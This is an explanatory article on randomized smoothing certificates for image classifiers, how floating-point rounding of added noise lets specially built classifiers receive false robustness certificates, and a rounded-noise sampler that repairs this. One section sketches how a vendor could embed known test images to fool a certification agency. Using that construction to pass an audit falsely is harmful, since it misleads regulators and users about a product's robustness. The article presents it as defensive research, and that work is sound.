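# Floating-point and implementation errors that void robustness certificates

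## What a robustness certificate promises and what the computer calculates

A robustness certificate is a claim that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Interest in certificates comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the classifier's answer wrong. An attacker can usually make one from a correctly classified image with changes too slight for the eye to notice. Most defences that looked strong when their inventors tested them failed once someone designed a better attack. A certificate would rule out adversarial examples within the stated distance of one input, even for attacks nobody has thought of.

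The proof behind a certificate is about real numbers, but the computer that produces the certificate rounds almost every number it handles, takes its "random" draws from a deterministic generator, and runs the network through library code that varies from machine to machine. If one of these differences is large enough, the program can issue a false certificate, meaning one whose region contains a counterexample, an input that the classifier labels differently from the certified input.

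A classifier F has a certificate of radius r at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. The distance is Euclidean, also called L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. For an image, the coordinates are pixel intensities on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a radius of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by all 255 steps of an 8-bit image, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

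### Randomized smoothing

Deterministic verifiers produce a certificate by working through the network's weights, layer by layer, to bound how far its outputs can move. In 2019 they could not handle networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of full-sized photographs. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier built from the network.

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. Add Gaussian noise to the input x, independently in each coordinate and with standard deviation σ (the noise level), and look at the answer f gives. Do this over all possible noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often:

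g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Cohen and colleagues proved the following about g. Suppose f returns class A with probability at least p under the noise around x, and p is above 1/2. Then g(x + δ) = A for every shift δ with

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. A bare majority therefore earns a radius of almost nothing, and the radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. (There is a version with a separate bound q for the runner-up class, where the radius is σ/2 times Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q). Setting q = 1 − p, the worst case, gives the formula above.)

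This works because the noisy copies of neighbouring points overlap. The noisy copies of x form a cloud that is densest near x, and those of a neighbouring point x′ form the same cloud, shifted. If x′ is one noise level away, the two clouds share about 62% of their mass. The overlap is the same in 3,000 dimensions as in one, because the clouds differ only along the direction from x to x′. So f cannot return A almost everywhere in the first cloud and almost nowhere in the second.

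For a given p, the worst possible f divides the space with one flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, with A on the side away from x′. For that f, moving a distance d lowers the probability of A from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches 1/2 at d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p gives A at least this probability after the same shift. Since the flat-boundary classifier is a possible f, no one can prove a larger radius from p alone.

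The theorem holds for any function f. This made smoothing the first certification method to work on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified correct classification for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

### The CERTIFY procedure

For a neural network there is no way to calculate p exactly. One has to sample, and Cohen and colleagues gave a procedure, CERTIFY, that later work on smoothing has mostly kept:

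1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x (100 by default), run f on each, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set of noisy copies (100,000) and count how many of them f assigns to the candidate class.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound, a number that the true probability falls below with chance at most α. The usual α, the failure probability, is 0.001.
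4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be fresh because a class may have come first in the small first sample by luck, and counting those votes again would overstate the class's probability. A bad guess in the first step does little harm, since the wrong class will almost always fail to reach 1/2 in the second and the procedure will abstain. The guarantee covers the procedure as a whole: with probability at least 1 − α, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, g is constant within that radius. At α = 0.001, this allows at most about ten false certificates on average over 10,000 test images.

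If σ = 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes go to the candidate, the lower bound is 0.99. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. At distance 1.0, the worst possible f still returns A with probability Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%. At distance 1.16, that probability falls to about 50%.

The radius is quite sensitive to the bound. It would be 0.64 with a bound of 0.9 instead of 0.99, and 1.55 with a bound of 0.999. The radius also has a ceiling, because even if all n votes agree, the best available lower bound is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes, this is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to roughly 1.9.

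Certification takes a lot of computation. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Seven years later, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certification still typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 network runs per input. Exact arithmetic would be far too slow for that many runs, so certification uses floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors.

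### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is a number in base-2 scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant bits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, explain the consequences of this limited precision with a toy 8-bit format, small enough to work through by hand. It has one bit for the sign, three for the exponent and four for the fraction. The exponent is the value of its three bits minus 3. The four fraction bits follow a leading 1, which the computer does not store because it is always there.

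In this format, 6.5 is 0 101 1010. The exponent bits 101 mean 5 − 3 = 2, the fraction bits 1010 stand for binary 1.1010, which is 1.625, and 1.625 × 2² = 6.5. With only four fraction bits, neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart between 2 and 4, 0.25 apart between 4 and 8, and 0.5 apart between 8 and 16.

The exact sum of 6.5 and 4.75 is 11.25, which is halfway between the representable numbers 11 and 11.5. The usual rounding rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which here is 11. Since 6.5 + 4.5 is exactly 11, adding either 4.5 or 4.75 to 6.5 gives the same computed result.

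If some results come up twice, others may not come up at all. The toy format includes 2.125, but reaching it from 6.5 would require adding −4.375, which the format can't represent. The nearest available numbers, −4.5 and −4.25, give 2 and 2.25. Adding a number to 6.5 therefore never gives 2.125, so anyone who sees that result can rule out 6.5 as the starting number.

The order of additions also matters. The true sum of 2.375, 3.75 and 3.25 is 9.375. Adding the first two gives 6.125, which rounds to 6, and adding 3.25 then gives 9.25, which rounds to 9. Adding the last two first gives exactly 7, and adding 2.375 then gives 9.375, which rounds to 9.5. The same problem occurs in larger formats. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision, which equals 0 when evaluated from left to right and 1 if the subtraction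 is done first.

Real floating-point formats differ from the toy format only in size. Their significant bits are the stored fraction bits plus the implicit leading 1. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the standard error model, in which one operation in a format with p significant bits has a relative error of at most 2⁻ᵖ, provided the result is neither too large nor too close to zero for the format.

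| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | Significant bits | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy (8-bit) | 1 / 3 / 4 | 5 | about 3% |
| Half (16-bit) | 1 / 5 / 10 | 11 | about 0.0005 |
| Single (32-bit) | 1 / 8 / 23 | 24 | about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Double (64-bit) | 1 / 11 / 52 | 53 | about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A neural network's calculations are mostly long sums, and the software orders the additions for speed. On a graphics processor, that order can depend on how many inputs the network processes at once. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the same calculation on the same input can give different results depending on the batch size. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that PyTorch, a common library for running networks, does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results for mathematically identical calculations.

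### Where the proof and the program part

Follow CERTIFY from the beginning and there are five places where the program does something other than what the theorem describes.

The theorem behind randomized smoothing requires independent draws from an exact normal distribution. A program instead uses a generator that produces a deterministic stream of integers and a sampler that converts them into approximately normal numbers. Voráček and Hein point out that the sampler's formula is correct only with unlimited precision. An attacker can also tamper with the generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) presents an attack on randomized smoothing that alters one bit in every 64.

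Then the program adds the noise to the input and rounds the result. The rounding errors are only around the eighth decimal place, but the overlap argument holds only if the noisy copies of x are also possible noisy copies of x′. Rounding can make them impossible as copies of x′, as in the 2.125 example. Voráček and Hein used this to build classifiers that receive badly false certificates.

The base classifier may be any function, even a random one, but every vote must come from the same function and must not depend on earlier votes. Voráček and Hein give a contrived example of a violation, an f that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on. Batch effects are a realistic and much milder example. A network that runs in batches of a thousand during certification and on single images afterwards is, strictly speaking, two slightly different functions. For ordinary networks the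 difference probably changes few votes, but certification includes no check for this.

Even without rounding, the estimate can be wrong if it measures a different probability from the one in the theorem. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs and takes a vote over the rest. If nine tenths of those votes agree, the probability that the proof controls is only 0.09, because the discarded inputs still count toward the total. Putting 0.9 into the radius formula is therefore a mistake, and in a published filter of this sort they found label changes inside the resulting radii. Separately, the confidence bound is itself the output of a numerical routine.

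Finally, the radius formula uses Φ⁻¹, which has no closed form, so a library approximates it, and an error in the wrong direction makes the radius too large. The remedy is to ensure that errors can only make the radius too small. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) does this for a radius that it finds by repeatedly halving an interval, with a tolerance that can shrink the radius but never makes the certificate unsound. Rounded interval arithmetic, which *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) applies to linear models and exact verifiers, is more general. It carries a lower and an upper limit through the whole calculation, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so that the true value always lies between them.

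The failure probability α accounts only for the chance of drawing unrepresentative samples. If the program samples from the wrong distribution, taking ten times as many samples gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probability and tends to increase the reported radius.

### Two senses of "sound"

A certification method is sound if it never issues a false certificate or, for smoothing, if it does so with probability at most α. Whether a certificate is false depends on which classifier it describes, and papers differ on which of two classifiers that is.

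Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a mathematical function in real arithmetic with exact weights and sums, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed network with its actual precision, order of operations, software and hardware. They define the deployed network as a function of the input and an environment, which includes the number format and every possible order of the additions. If the order varies unpredictably between runs, the network's output is the set of all results with nonzero probability, and a certificate is true only if it holds for every result in that set.

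*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between what a certificate promises and what the computer calculates the "implementation gap". Much of this gap comes from details that are not available to the verifier. ONNX, the usual file format for giving a network to a verifier, does not record the order of operations. The software that later runs the network may choose among several algorithms for the same layer or merge two layers into one, and the standard mathematical libraries do not always round correctly. The gap can also make a network look less robust than it is. On some competition benchmarks, verifiers that use real-number arithmetic have reported counterexamples that do not exist in the floating-point network.

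Murray distinguishes rounding in the verifier's own calculation from rounding in the network's execution. Exact fractions or rounded intervals can make the verifier's calculation safe, but they don't account for rounding in the network's execution, because even a flawless calculation describes only the ideal network.

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier f, so f can be defined as the network as executed, rounding included. Rounding errors inside the network then don't invalidate the certificate, as long as the execution stays the same from call to call. Deterministic verifiers can't do this, because their proofs track specific weights through specific sums. For smoothing, the problems arise outside f, mainly in the addition of noise that produces f's input.

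## Adding noise in floating point can produce badly wrong certificates

To make a noisy copy of an input, a program adds a noise value to each coordinate and rounds the sum. Voráček and Hein found that the original input can often be identified from the rounded sum, and that a base classifier built to exploit this can receive certificates with radii that are much too large. Their smallest example, a nine-line program, certifies a radius of 1.26 although there is a counterexample at distance 0.82.

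### Testing where a number came from

Take a known value a and a number x. Is there any noise value that gives x when a program adds it to a and rounds? The test is to subtract a from x, add it back, and check whether the result is x again:

F_a(x) = 1 if (x ⊖ a) ⊕ a = x, and 0 otherwise.

The circled signs stand for floating-point operations, which round their results. In exact arithmetic the test would be useless, because (x − a) + a always equals x.

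In the toy 8-bit format, let a be 6.5. The number 11 is a possible noisy copy of 6.5, since 6.5 + 4.75 rounds to 11. It passes the test because 11 − 6.5 is 4.5, and 4.5 + 6.5 is 11. The subtraction gives 4.5 instead of the original noise value, 4.75, but adding either to 6.5 gives 11. No noise value added to 6.5 gives 2.125, and this number fails the test. The difference 2.125 − 6.5 is −4.375, which rounds to −4.5, and −4.5 + 6.5 is 2, not 2.125.

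A number x that passes is certainly reachable from a, because adding the noise value x ⊖ a to a gives x. Almost every number reachable from a also passes. For this, Voráček and Hein rely on a 1975 result by John Reiser and Donald Knuth, who showed that subtracting one of the terms from a rounded sum and then adding it back returns the same sum, with rare exceptions. In the workshop version of their paper, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), Voráček and Hein put the exceptions at roughly one in 10⁸ random trials. F_a therefore detects noisy copies of a almost exactly.

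A similar leak was already known in differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's data. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the lowest bits of a noisy statistic can undo much of that protection. Randomized smoothing grew out of differential privacy and kept the practice of adding noise in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### A radius of 1.26 with a counterexample at 0.82

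The program works on a single number, which could represent the brightness of one pixel. It sets a = 210/255 ≈ 0.82 and uses F_a as the base classifier, with a noise level of 0.5, a failure probability of 0.001 and 100,000 noise values. With the same noise values, the hit rate (the share of noisy copies that pass the test) is 1.0 around a and 0.46 around 0. The smoothed classifier returns the majority answer, which is 1 at a and 0 at the point 0.

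To keep the program short, Voráček and Hein get the lower confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a fixed margin from the observed hit rate. The certificate at a then comes out as follows:

- margin = √(ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 100,000)) = √(6.908 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0059
- lower bound = 1 − 0.0059 = 0.9941
- radius = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9941) ≈ 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26

The Clopper-Pearson bound, which is tighter and more usual in smoothing, gives a radius of 1.9 from the same votes.

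A radius of 1.26 around a = 0.82 covers every intensity from black to white. If the hit rate at a is at least 0.9941, the theorem guarantees a hit rate of at least Φ(2.52 − 0.82/0.5), or about 81%, at the point 0. The measured hit rate there is 46%. Sampling error is too small to explain this. With 100,000 votes, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, so 46% is more than 20 standard errors below one half. Both hit rates are accurate estimates, but the certificate is false because the theorem's link between them does not hold for rounded sums.

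The 46% follows from the spacing of double-precision numbers. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻⁵³ apart, and the spacing halves each time the numbers get half as large. Starting from a, the sum lands near 0 only if the noise is near −0.82. Both a and the noise are then multiples of 2⁻⁵³, so their sum is too. Starting from 0, the sum equals the noise, which can have many more binary places when it is near 0. Most of these values cannot be reached from a.

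About 26% of the noisy copies of 0 fall between 0.32 and 1.65, where subtracting a involves no rounding, and all of these pass. Somewhat more than a quarter of the other 74% also pass, because their last few bits happen to fit. In total, about 46% pass.

This problem depends only on the ratio between the spacings, not on the size of the rounding errors, so a more precise number format does not help. Voráček and Hein tested their examples in single and double precision, and expect half precision to behave the same way.

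The example also works when a few noisy copies fail the test at the certified point. This happens at 200/255, where the same classifier, still built around 210/255, returns 1. The certificate there again covers all 256 intensities, including 0.

In real arithmetic, F_a returns 1 for every input. A constant classifier is perfectly robust, so the certificate is true of the mathematical function that the formula seems to describe, but false of the floating-point classifier that actually runs.

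### From one number to images

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. The simplest extension applies F_a to one of these values and ignores the rest. Every image with intensity 210/255 at that position then gets class 1 with a certified radius of 1.26, and every image with intensity 0 there gets class 0. Changing that value from 210/255 to 0 moves an image by only 0.82, which is within the certified radius but changes the class, so the certificate is wrong.

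A much more sensitive classifier, G_a, stores a whole image a, runs the test on all 3,072 values, and returns 1 only if every value passes. True noisy copies of the stored image almost never fail at any given position, so they still pass the whole test nearly every time. With noise level 1 and 100,000 samples, G_a has a certified radius of 3.81 at a, the largest that this number of samples can give.

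For almost any other image, the hit rate is below one half. Voráček and Hein took every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, picked 512 of its 3,072 values at random, and raised each by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image allows. This moves the image a distance of √512/255 ≈ 0.089, too small a change to see. Every altered image had a hit rate of at most 0.2. Given a hit rate as high as the one at a, the theorem guarantees at least 0.9999 at this distance. The altered images are therefore counterexamples, and the certified radius is about 43 times their distance from the originals.

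This is far worse than the one-number example, even though each value changes far less, because all the values must pass the test. If each of the 512 altered values independently fails 0.3% of the time, all of them pass in only about a fifth of the noisy copies.

G_a recognises only one image, so Voráček and Hein define H_A to cover a whole test set. H_A stores a set A of images and returns 1 if the noisy copy passes the full test for any of them. Voráček and Hein point out that a standard network of linear layers and ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero) can compute H_A. For example, one layer could subtract the stored values, the next could add them back, and another could take the difference from the original input. A very large weight could then turn any nonzero difference into a failed test.

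H_A by itself gives the same answer for all the stored images. To get a classifier that looks accurate as well as robust, Voráček and Hein turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class problem, with its first five categories as class 0 and the other five as class 1. They took the first 500 test images of each class, and built a base classifier M that works like this:

1. If the noisy copy passes the test for a stored image of class 1, return 1.
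2. Otherwise, if it passes for a stored image of class 0, return 0.
3. If it passes for neither, look at the first colour value only, and return 1 if it is above 127/255 and 0 if not.

The third rule does not depend on what the picture shows. Still, their Proposition 4.1 states that standard smoothing with noise level 1 gives M a certified accuracy of 100% on these 1,000 images at a radius of 3, with a failure probability of 0.001, while each image has a counterexample within a distance of 1.

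Every counterexample is made by lowering all values except the first by 1/255, which takes the image off the stored lists, and moving the first value by 240/255, upwards for an image of class 0 and downwards for one of class 1. The total distance is √(240² + 3,071)/255 ≈ 0.97. M then classifies by the first value alone, and at least about 67% of the noisy copies have a first value on the wrong side of 127/255. Some of the altered images contain values below 0 or above 1, so they can't be displayed as pictures, but the certificate, as stated, covers those points too.

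The evidence for Proposition 4.1 is partly computational. Certifying a radius of 3 takes about 99,900 agreeing votes out of 100,000, and a run of that size needs about a day on a 64-core machine. Voráček and Hein consider 100 noisy copies per image enough for a demonstration. With the Clopper-Pearson bound, 100 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 1.5, but the counterexample is at 0.97, so the certificates are false even on the small run. The workshop version stated the result for the full CIFAR-10 test set but demonstrated it on 1,000 images with 50 noise samples each. The later conference version claims it only for those 1,000 images.

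### Why the theorem does not apply

The proof of the smoothing theorem depends on the overlap between the noisy copies of neighbouring inputs. In the one-number example, 46% of the noisy copies of 0 are also possible noisy copies of a, but with thousands of coordinates there is almost no overlap.

Voráček and Hein measured how quickly the overlap between two intensities' rounded sums disappears. With noise level 1, they searched within two steps of each of the 256 intensities for another that shares as few rounded sums with it as possible. For every intensity from 5/255 up, a noisy copy has less than a 0.99 chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the neighbour they found. For most intensities the chance is lower still.

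A loss of 1% sounds harmless. But consider a CIFAR-10 image in which at least half of the values, 1,536 of them, are 5/255 or more, and replace each of these by its least compatible neighbour. The noise is independent in each coordinate, so the probability that a noisy copy of the original is also a possible copy of the altered image is at most

0.99¹⁵³⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or two in ten million. The two images are at most 0.31 apart. In real arithmetic, noise clouds at that distance would share about 88% of their mass.

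When CERTIFY draws 100,000 noisy copies of the original image, the expected number that could also have come from the altered image is 0.02, and in about 98 runs out of 100 there are none. In those runs, CERTIFY counts votes only on points that the altered image can never produce, so the count gives almost no information about the altered image without some assumption about the base classifier. The theorem makes no such assumption, which is a weakness here because it allows the base classifier to be any function, including F_a and others like it.

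Unlike the rounding errors inside the network, the rounding errors in adding noise cannot be treated as part of the base classifier, because the generator rounds the noise before the addition. If the program drew noise with unlimited precision and rounded only the sum, the rounding would be a fixed function of x + ε, which the theorem allows. Instead, the available noise values form a grid that is fine near 0 and coarser further out, and adding the noise to an image moves the whole grid along with the image. The noisy copies of two different images therefore lie on two different grids. The result depends on x as well as x + ε, so no function of x + ε alone can reproduce it.

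Voráček and Hein note that the false certificate in their program is not caused by imperfect sampling from the normal distribution, which they regard as a separate gap in the guarantee. The grids would remain even with a perfect normal sampler that rounded each value correctly to the nearest floating-point number.

### What this means for ordinary networks

All of these classifiers were built to fail, and nobody has shown that a network trained normally to recognise images picks up the same information from the low bits. It would be a little surprising if one did, because such a network mostly responds to features of the image far larger than a change in the eighth decimal place.

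The examples are also somewhat brittle, because every step has to use the same precision. If a program converts the pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 in single precision and then switches to double, it loses the low bits that the test relies on, and Voráček and Hein expect that the published results would probably no longer hold. This makes the examples harder to reproduce by accident, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone who writes the classifier and knows how the certification program handles its numbers.

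Voráček and Hein compared standard smoothing with their repaired version on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The share of images certified at any given radius differed by at most one percentage point, and neither method was consistently ahead, so the differences look like sampling error. This is decent evidence that these networks' votes hardly depend on how the program rounds the noise. It doesn't prove that the standard certificates are true, and Voráček and Hein themselves say that the lack of a counterexample is no proof of correctness.

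A proof would be hard to get for networks of this kind. The usual approach multiplies together bounds for the separate layers to bound how much the network can magnify a small change in its input. For the deep networks common in smoothing, this gives factors between about 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰. These are too large to rule out that a change in even the eighth decimal place alters the answer, though the real effect is surely much smaller.

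The attacks in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* work on unmodified models and unaltered test images, whereas Voráček and Hein use artificial classifiers. But the counterexamples in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* are at the very edge of the certified region, and some are closer than the stated radius only by an amount in the 13th decimal place. Such a certificate is still false, though the error is tolerable for most purposes. The errors in Voráček and Hein's certificates are far larger. The radius for G_a is more than 40 times the distance to a counterexample, and the radius of 1.26 in the one-number example is about one and a half times the distance to a counterexample there, so a small safety margin would not fix either certificate.

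Researchers still publish smoothing results without closing this gap, though some acknowledge it. In September 2026, Khilji and colleagues said their confidence statements hold in real arithmetic and, citing Voráček and Hein, declined to claim soundness against an adversary who exploits floating point. For one experiment, they also recomputed the certificates from the stored vote counts with rigorous interval arithmetic, and the reported numbers of certified images did not change. Because that check starts from the counts, it does not cover the noise generation or the network's runs, so it could not detect a classifier like G_a.

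This problem probably poses little danger to someone certifying their own network in good faith. The danger is greater when the person who supplies the classifier benefits from a large radius.

### Passing a test on known images

Voráček and Hein sketch how a vendor might use their construction to deceive a certification agency. They compare it to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Szász and colleagues use a related idea against deterministic verifiers, with networks that detect the environment they are running in.

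Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks that security measures should prevent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The article doesn't prescribe a way to measure robustness, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Certified robustness on a standard test set would be an obvious candidate.

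Suppose an agency runs CERTIFY on a vendor's classifier, and the vendor knows the test images because they are public or have leaked. The vendor starts with M, the classifier from Proposition 4.1, and stores the test images and their correct labels in it. On a test image, nearly all of M's votes agree. On any other image, M votes according to the first colour value, and with noise level 1 the share of votes for class 1 lies between about 31% and 69%. The product can therefore use an ordinary network when the share is between 10% and 90%, and M otherwise. This combined classifier has M's false certificates on the test set and behaves like the ordinary network on all other images.

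A vendor could also place the switch inside the base classifier, which receives one noisy copy at a time. If a copy passes the test for a stored image, the classifier returns the stored label. Otherwise it runs the ordinary network. The agency could then use CERTIFY unmodified. For a test image that the ordinary network gets wrong, the agency would record a correct answer with a radius of up to 3.8, although changing a few hundred of the image's values by one intensity step would bring back the wrong answer. Storing 1,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about three million numbers, fewer than many image networks contain.

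A vendor who knows the test images could also cheat without the rounding trick, by building a classifier that recognises those images and nearby inputs and labels them correctly. In exact arithmetic the theorem would still hold for this classifier, so its certificates would be true for the test images, though unrepresentative of the product. The rounding trick makes the certificates false even for the test images.

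The scheme works only on exact copies of the stored images. If the agency used secret test images, or changed a few hundred values of each test image by one step before certifying it, most of the votes would come from the ordinary network and the extra radius would disappear. But a vendor might find another way to use the low bits, so it would be safer for the agency to stop the leak itself by drawing noise that is already rounded, as Voráček and Hein propose. The program built around 210/255 then gets a radius of only 0.6, which no longer reaches the counterexample at 0.82.

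## Drawing noise that is already rounded

The false certificates described so far arise because the program rounds the noise before adding it to the image, so the set of possible noisy copies depends on the image. Voráček and Hein solve this by drawing whole-number noise from a precomputed table. The noisy copies of every image then fall on the same grid, and for 8-bit images the change adds almost no running time and barely affects accuracy. They also considered two repairs that would leave the noise generator unchanged.

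### Repairs that keep the ordinary noise

One option is to treat the rounding errors as an attack. For each noisy copy, the program would have to show that no change as small as a rounding error can alter the base classifier's answer. If it can't show this, it counts the copy as a vote against the candidate class. The vote of a noisy copy then becomes

min F(x + ε + e), taken over all possible rounding errors e,

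where F returns 1 for the candidate class and 0 otherwise. The errors are around 10⁻⁸ per coordinate in single precision and 10⁻⁴ in half precision.

This repair needs a certificate for the base classifier at every noisy copy, but people use smoothing because they can't get such certificates for large networks. The layer-by-layer bounds from the previous section are far too loose, so the program would have to reject every copy.

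A more promising option is to round each noisy copy coarsely, say to steps of 0.01, before the classifier receives it. An error of 10⁻⁸ then changes the rounded value only if the noisy value lies almost exactly on the boundary between two steps, which happens to roughly one value in a million. About 99.7% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, contain no value that close to a boundary. For an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, the share falls to about 86%.

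The program has to count the remaining copies as votes against the candidate class. For ImageNet, this limits the class probability to about 0.86 and the radius to about 1.08σ, compared with the 3.81σ that 100,000 unanimous votes would normally give. In half precision, about one value in a hundred lies too close to a boundary, so almost no noisy copy is safe.

Coarse rounding also leaves the Gaussian sampler unverified. The allowance of 10⁻⁸ covers the rounding in the addition, but nobody has shown that it covers the sampler's errors too.

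Still, if the classifier only receives rounded values, the program can draw them directly, without generating unrounded ones first.

### The threshold sampler

Pixel intensities here are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the noise level σ is measured in the same units. Voráček and Hein put a rounding map g in front of the base classifier F, which sends every real number to the nearest whole number between −k and 255 + k. The margin k allows for noise that pushes a pixel below 0 or above 255.

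If a pixel has intensity x, the chance that its noisy, rounded value equals a is the area under the normal curve within half a step of a:

P(g(x + ε) = a) = Φ((a + ½ − x)/σ) − Φ((a − ½ − x)/σ).

The two end values, −k and 255 + k, also collect everything beyond them.

One table for the rounded noise is enough for all 256 intensities. Because x is a whole number, rounding x + ε gives the same result as rounding ε and then adding x.

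The program builds the table once for each noise level:

1. For every whole number j that the noise can take, calculate Φ((j + ½)/σ), the chance that the rounded noise is at most j. Do this in high-precision arithmetic.
2. Multiply by 2⁶⁴ and keep the whole part. This is the threshold T_j. The last threshold is 2⁶⁴ itself.

It then makes each noisy copy, one colour value at a time:

3. Draw a whole number t from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, with every number equally likely.
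4. If t equals one of the thresholds, mark the whole copy as failed. Otherwise the noise is the smallest j whose threshold is above t.
5. Add j to the pixel's intensity. If the result is below −k or above 255 + k, replace it with the nearer limit.

Steps 3 to 5 use only whole numbers, so they involve no rounding. But the procedure assumes that the 64-bit integers are uniform and independent, which depends on the random number generator.

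### A table worked by hand

Suppose a picture has a single pixel, either black (0) or white (1). Let the noise level be one step and the margin k also be 1, so noisy values run from −1 to 2. The noise then has to cover −2 to 2, because moving either pixel value to either limit takes at most two steps. With 8-bit draws instead of 64-bit ones, the multiplier is 2⁸ = 256.

| Rounded noise j | Exact noise | Probability | 256 × chance of at most j | Threshold | Draws that give j |
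|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | below −1.5 | 6.7% | 17.10 | 17 | 0–16 |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 24.2% | 78.99 | 78 | 18–77 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 38.3% | 177.01 | 177 | 79–176 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.2% | 238.90 | 238 | 178–237 |
| 2 | above 1.5 | 6.7% | 256 | 256 | 239–255 |

A draw of 200 gives noise of 1, which raises a white pixel from 1 to 2. A draw of 245 gives noise of 2, which would raise it to 3, so the program clips the result to 2. Together these two noise values have a probability of 30.9%, the same as the chance that an exact normal draw centered on 1 lands above 1.5 and rounds to 2 or more.

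The draws 17, 78, 177 and 238 are missing from the last column because none of them determines the rounded noise. Each draw t stands for all the real numbers between t/256 and (t + 1)/256. An ideal sampler would pick a real number between 0 and 1, convert it to normal noise with Φ⁻¹, and round. For t = 200, every real number in the interval leads to the same rounded noise, so it doesn't matter which one the ideal sampler would have picked. For t = 17, the exact boundary is at 17.10/256, so the first tenth of the interval leads to −2 and the rest to −1.

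### Draws that hit a threshold

In the 8-bit example, 4 draws in 256 are ambiguous, but 64-bit draws almost never are. Voráček and Hein consider a table with about 4,000 thresholds, slightly fewer than 2¹², so the chance of hitting one is at most 2¹²⁻⁶⁴ for each colour value. Certifying an ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies involves about 2³⁴ colour values, so the chance of even one ambiguous draw is at most 2⁴⁶⁻⁶⁴ = 2⁻¹⁸, or about four in a million.

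The rule in step 4 keeps the failure probability at the usual 0.001. A failed copy stays in the total but counts as a vote against the candidate, so the recorded number of votes for the candidate cannot exceed the number an ideal sampler would have produced. A lower confidence bound that is valid for the ideal count is therefore valid for the recorded count too. A program that ignored these cases would have to add four in a million to the failure probability.

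The draws need to be this long. With 32-bit integers, about 13% of the noisy ImageNet copies would contain an ambiguous value, and the radius would shrink about as much as it does with coarse rounding.

### Why the Gaussian theorem still applies

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that starts by rounding its input. The program's votes have exactly the distribution of F(g(x + ε)), where g is the rounding step, F classifies the rounded input, and ε is true normal noise, which the program never calculates. The usual radius formula therefore holds for the classifier that applies g and then F.

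Rounding now applies to the sum x + ε, so the noisy copies of neighbouring images fall on the same grid and overlap at least as much as they did before rounding. For the two CIFAR-10 images in the previous section, which are 0.31 apart, the overlap is back to at least 88%.

Khilji and colleagues prove a more general result for clipping, projection and randomized repairs of the noisy input. The Gaussian certificate still holds after these steps if the program applies the same processing to noisy copies of every image, but it can fail if the processing depends on the image.

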